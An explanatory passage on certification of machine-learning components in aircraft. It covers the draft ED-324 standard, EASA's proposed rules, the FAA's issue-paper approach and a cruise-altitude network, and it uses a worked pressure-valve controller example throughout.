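SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), summarised the gap. In conventional projects, people design software for other people to read, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to the function's purpose.

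An engineer can show an inspector the requirement behind the 25 in the controller's formula, but can explain a network weight of 0.38 only by saying that training on those data produced it. Cofer (2023), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, adds that the network's lines of code do not represent design choices that trace to specific requirements either. The code would be much the same for a network that recognised runways.

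Developers also can't use structural coverage to find unwanted behaviour in a neural network, as they can with the controller's leftover laptop routine. Every test uses the same weights that can produce an equally dangerous response to some rare input, so covering those weights doesn't reveal the problem.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a different reason for the gap, arguing that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output and that a trained network does not satisfy this assumption. The networks regulators are considering do satisfy it. Kyle Ford of Collins, quoted by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, explains that engineers freeze the model before installation, after which it always gives the same output for the same input. The frozen model still lacks a stated reason for each part of its design.

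### The draft standard ED-324

The committee is drafting ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. The standard is meant to become a means of compliance, as DO-178C is for ordinary software, but its publication has been delayed repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. SAE's first ballot that spring drew about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

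The first edition of ED-324 will cover only models that engineers train before installation, on examples with known answers, and then leave unchanged. It will not cover assurance levels stricter than C. If the pressure controller were the workers' only protection and belonged at level A, its developers could not use ED-324 for a neural network in it. They might be able to if an independent mechanical valve justified a lower level.

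ED-324 adds a layer called the machine learning constituent between the system and its software. Engineers treat the constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need, as a single unit. For the controller, it would be the network and the code that prepares the sensor readings. The usual system standard applies above this layer, and DO-178C applies to the software below it.

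Engineers often draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the checks on each level. ED-324 has two Vs in a row, which form a W. In the first V, engineers design, train and verify the model. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's computer and verify the result. EASA and the company Daedalean had already described this W shape in *CoDANN II* (2021).

| Step | Main artefact | What engineers check | Example for the controller |
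|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements and operating domain | They are correct and complete | Pressures from 0 to 16 bar, with these sensors |
| Data management | Data requirements and datasets | The data meet their requirements | Enough readings at every pressure, none from maintenance weeks |
| Model design | Trained model | Accuracy, stability and robustness, including on new data | Command within 2 percentage points of the correct value |
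| Handover | Model description | It defines every calculation without ambiguity | The weights, the ReLU function and the number format |
| Implementation | Code and hardware | The installed model reproduces the trained one | Same commands on the plant's processor, within a small margin |

In the chain from system requirements to code, a person can check the links at either end by comparing a data requirement with the system requirement behind it, or the code with the model description. A person can't check the trained weights against the dataset this way, so engineers have to rely on tests or proofs of the finished model.

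### Operating domains and data requirements

The operating domain, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the model has to work, and it determines what data the engineers need. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) notes that a model's domain may be wider than the system's, to make the model more robust, or narrower, to keep the design feasible.

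*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) applies the draft standard to a camera system that helps an aircraft land. The engineers start with the approaches the aircraft may fly and use geometry to work out how the runway can appear in the image. They add concepts from landing experts and then write requirements for the data. If no dataset can meet these requirements, the engineers may have to change the architecture or the operating domain of the whole system.

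The same could happen with the pressure controller if its domain extended to 16 bar but the plant's logs contained nothing above 11. The engineers would find this gap before training, and could then either generate more data or restrict the network to pressures up to 11 bar and let ordinary code open the valve fully above that.

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends making data requirements verifiable and covering each requirement allocated to the machine learning with a data requirement, a model requirement or both. "At least 1,000 readings in each 1-bar interval from 8 to 16" is verifiable because anyone can count the readings. "The data shall be representative" is as unverifiable as R5 unless somebody specifies what the data should represent and how closely.

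EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the domain into cells and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. Dividing the controller's pressure alone into steps of 0.1 bar gives 160 cells. A runway camera has to cope with many conditions, including visibility, sun angle, distance and runway markings. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give ten billion cells, and most would be empty in any dataset that people could collect.

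A test in a cell also checks only one point in it. Engineers can extend the result to the whole cell by proving a limit on how fast the command changes with pressure. If it changes by at most 50 percentage points per bar, the command anywhere in a 0.1-bar cell is within 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points of the value tested in the middle. This works for a single pressure reading, but it is much harder for images.

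### From the trained model to the installed one

Programmers in the second V use the model description as their specification. It has to define each operation and how the operations fit together, but it leaves out everything that matters only during training. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA propose a way to show that the installed model keeps the properties engineers verified in the trained one.

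Their method gives the installed model an error budget. If the largest acceptable error is R, the trained model's largest error is E, and the installed model never differs from the trained one by more than D, then

E + D ≤ R

guarantees that the installed model's error is acceptable too. Valot and colleagues derive similar budgets for other measures, such as average error.

The network from the last section, 24.6 × ReLU(p − 6) − 24.4 × ReLU(p − 10), has its largest error at 10 bar, where its command is 98.4 instead of 100, an error of 1.6 percentage points. If the command may be up to 2 points from the correct value, the installed version may differ from the original network by at most 0.4 points. Rounding the weights to 25 and −24 changes the command by 6.4 points at 16 bar, so that version fails.

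This check is sound for the readings in the test data, but it is not complete. Between 6 and 10 bar, the rounded network is exactly right but differs from the trained network by up to 1.6 points, so it would fail the check even if the plant never used higher pressures. If the test data stopped at 8.5 bar, the rounded network would pass, because the check does not cover readings that are not in the data.

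How closely the two models match depends on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth adds how the processor carries them out. Only the fourth aims for bit-for-bit identical results. In their trials on industrial models, versions with lower numerical precision could still satisfy the properties of the original, so many projects may not need the fourth level.

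### Formal methods

Valot and colleagues report that neither ED-324 nor EASA's guidance aims to prescribe particular tools or methods, so network verifiers are one option among several. The ED-324 committee has considered these verifiers, and Cofer presents the use of formal methods in the standard in a video announced in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025).

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that developers cannot meet EASA's objectives by statistical testing alone. That is true of a requirement like R1, which must hold at every pressure, but less true of a requirement that allows a certain error rate, which statistical tests can support. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, so a developer may need proofs for some requirements and tests for others.

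### EASA's proposal

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the notice discusses both supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which uses data without them.

EASA classifies AI systems by how they work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for instance by suggesting a radio frequency. A Level 2 system cooperates with a person and may act under their oversight. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from assurance levels. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The pressure controller acts by itself, so it would be at least Level 2, and Level 3 if nobody supervised it.

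The proposal's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the model meets its requirements and copes with new data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the objectives in the concept papers that preceded the proposal:

- Developers define quality requirements for the data, including completeness and correct labels, and verify that the data meet them.
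- They choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect real operations.
- They give a quantified bound on how much worse the model may do on new data.
- They document every change between the trained model and the installed one, and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.
- If they rely on the training software for assurance, they qualify it.

The last objective treats training software like a compiler. EASA would prefer developers to rely on the training software as little as possible and check the model it produces. This makes sense because a faulty training run matters only if the resulting model is unacceptable.

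EASA also requires two kinds of explanation. Engineers and certifiers need enough technical information to investigate and justify the model's behaviour, and pilots and other users need to understand its outputs well enough to act on them. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions.

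The pilots' rule would exclude most deep networks, while EASA's would allow some with safeguards such as an independent monitor. EASA's position seems better for verifiability. An image showing which pixels influenced a network may help an engineer find a fault, but it does not show that the network will recognise the next runway. A monitor could limit the harm if the network fails.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially refuse applications with machine learning at assurance levels A or B. A model also cannot get a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. Halldale adds that safety-related models are not allowed to keep learning in service.

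None of this is binding yet. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the consultation closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. The agency had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but had not released it by September. In June it had instead released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In the meantime, EASA can set conditions for individual projects.

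### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency tells developers to use existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. For anything new, the FAA and the developer agree on a means of compliance and record it in an "issue paper" for that project.

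The FAA also has an objection to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the model that will actually fly. It has described six characteristics for which it expects developers to write requirements and supply evidence:

| Characteristic | Possible question about the controller |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its commands match the correct ones in the data? |
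| Behaviour | What does it do inside and outside the range of 0 to 16 bar? |
| Expected error | How large will its error be on new readings? |
| Confidence | How certain is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the command move if the reading changes by 0.1 bar? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid pressure? |

Most of these are measurable properties of the finished network, and a verifier can check them without knowing how the network was trained. The European approach differs mainly in emphasis, since EASA also asks for performance, robustness and evidence about new data. A developer who has to satisfy both agencies could reuse much of the evidence, but might have to present it twice.

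In June 2026 the FAA's research programme published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, which goes further than the roadmap's preference for existing ones. The project ran from 2021 to 2024, so the report does not assess the latest draft of ED-324 or EASA's proposal.

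One technique the report assesses is run-time assurance, in which a simpler component monitors the learned one and takes over if it behaves unsafely. In the plant, ordinary code could calculate 25(p − 6) and override the network whenever the two commands differed by more than 5 percentage points. Engineers could then verify the monitor by conventional methods and rely less on the network. This is easy only because the controller has a formula. A monitor for a runway detector would need another way to identify errors, such as comparing the detected position with one from satellite navigation, and would be only as reliable as that check.

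The FAA is also funding research on level A systems, where both agencies are most cautious. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA report by GE researchers, applies the overarching properties to a learned system at this level. It examines how to argue that such a system is safe, but does not authorize installing one.

### The cruise-altitude network

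A small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots is the clearest case of a regulator accepting evidence for a learned component. It belongs at level D, the lowest level with any DO-178C objectives, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that it met its requirements.

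After working together for over a year, the two agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that this means of compliance applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The approval covers how Collins may show that the network complies, not the finished equipment. One of the three writers works for Collins.

In an industry panel that Evans reported on, Ford said that the company had chosen a modest function to test the certification path itself. That choice also made verification easier. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers can use that algorithm as an oracle to generate as many correct answers as they need. A runway detector has no such oracle. DO-178C also does not require developers to verify low-level requirements or source code at level D, so the trace that machine learning breaks is one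 the FAA would have examined least closely anyway. The case is good evidence that a regulator will accept a learned component at level D, but weak evidence about level C.

In 2024, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several companies had applied for EASA approval and that the agency expected to give its first formal approvals by the end of that year. Ryan's account of EASA's programme the following September describes proposed rules and demonstrations, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, but mentions no approved airborne system.

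### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which complements ISO 26262 and covers safety throughout the development and use of AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full international standard. In March, SAE International (2026) added J3321, an information report on verifying and validating AI components. The report can help a carmaker choose methods, but it has no mandatory requirements for an assessor to enforce.

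The EU AI Act legally requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers may assess some systems themselves. If the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, that assessment has to cover the Act's requirements too.

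Pressure equipment is on the Act's list of such products. If the plant's vessel needed an outside assessment and a neural network controlled its relief valve as a safety component, the assessor would have to consider the network's accuracy and robustness, though the Act does not require proof of either.

EASA (2026) explains that Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law. The Act's own assessment does not apply directly to aircraft, and EASA's proposal is meant to apply the Act's requirements to manufacturers through aviation rules instead.

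The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under its original text, the high-risk requirements applied from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as pressure equipment. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers planning an assessment will need to check which dates apply.

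### Process evidence as a substitute

A sceptic could say that regulators ask for records of data and training because nobody can verify the network itself. The FAA's objection to ED-324 is a mild form of this criticism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* adds that neither ED-324 nor EASA's proposal has a structural test of whether the document governing an AI system is complete.

The usual reply is that conventional certification has always relied on process. The FAA adopted development assurance because nobody could test complex systems exhaustively, and no DO-178C objective directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Ford sees no need to reinvent assurance, because engineers judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it is implemented.

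Process evidence is weaker for a trained network than for conventional software, although the reply is right about the history. In a conventional project, a reviewer can compare the output of each step with its input, and will notice if the approved limit is 8 and the code contains 80. Nobody can compare a dataset with a network's weights in this way. A team could keep perfect records of good data and a well-run training process and still produce a network that opens the valve too little at 9 bar, and only tests or proofs of the trained network would reveal the fault.

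Certification therefore has to rely more on tests, which can provide enough evidence only at the lower assurance levels. By the calculation in the testability section, 100 rigs would have to run for about six months without a failure to support the rate associated with level C, and about 53 years for level B. The regulators' limit falls close to the point where testing stops being practical, although they did not derive it from this calculation and a software assurance level does not specify a failure rate.

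Learned components also have almost none of the service experience that conventional processes have gained over decades. Starting with functions like the altitude adviser is a sensible way to gain some. But a wrong altitude recommendation will rarely cause an accident, so a clean safety record would be weak evidence that the network is usually right. Operators would also have to record its bad recommendations, including those that pilots ignored.
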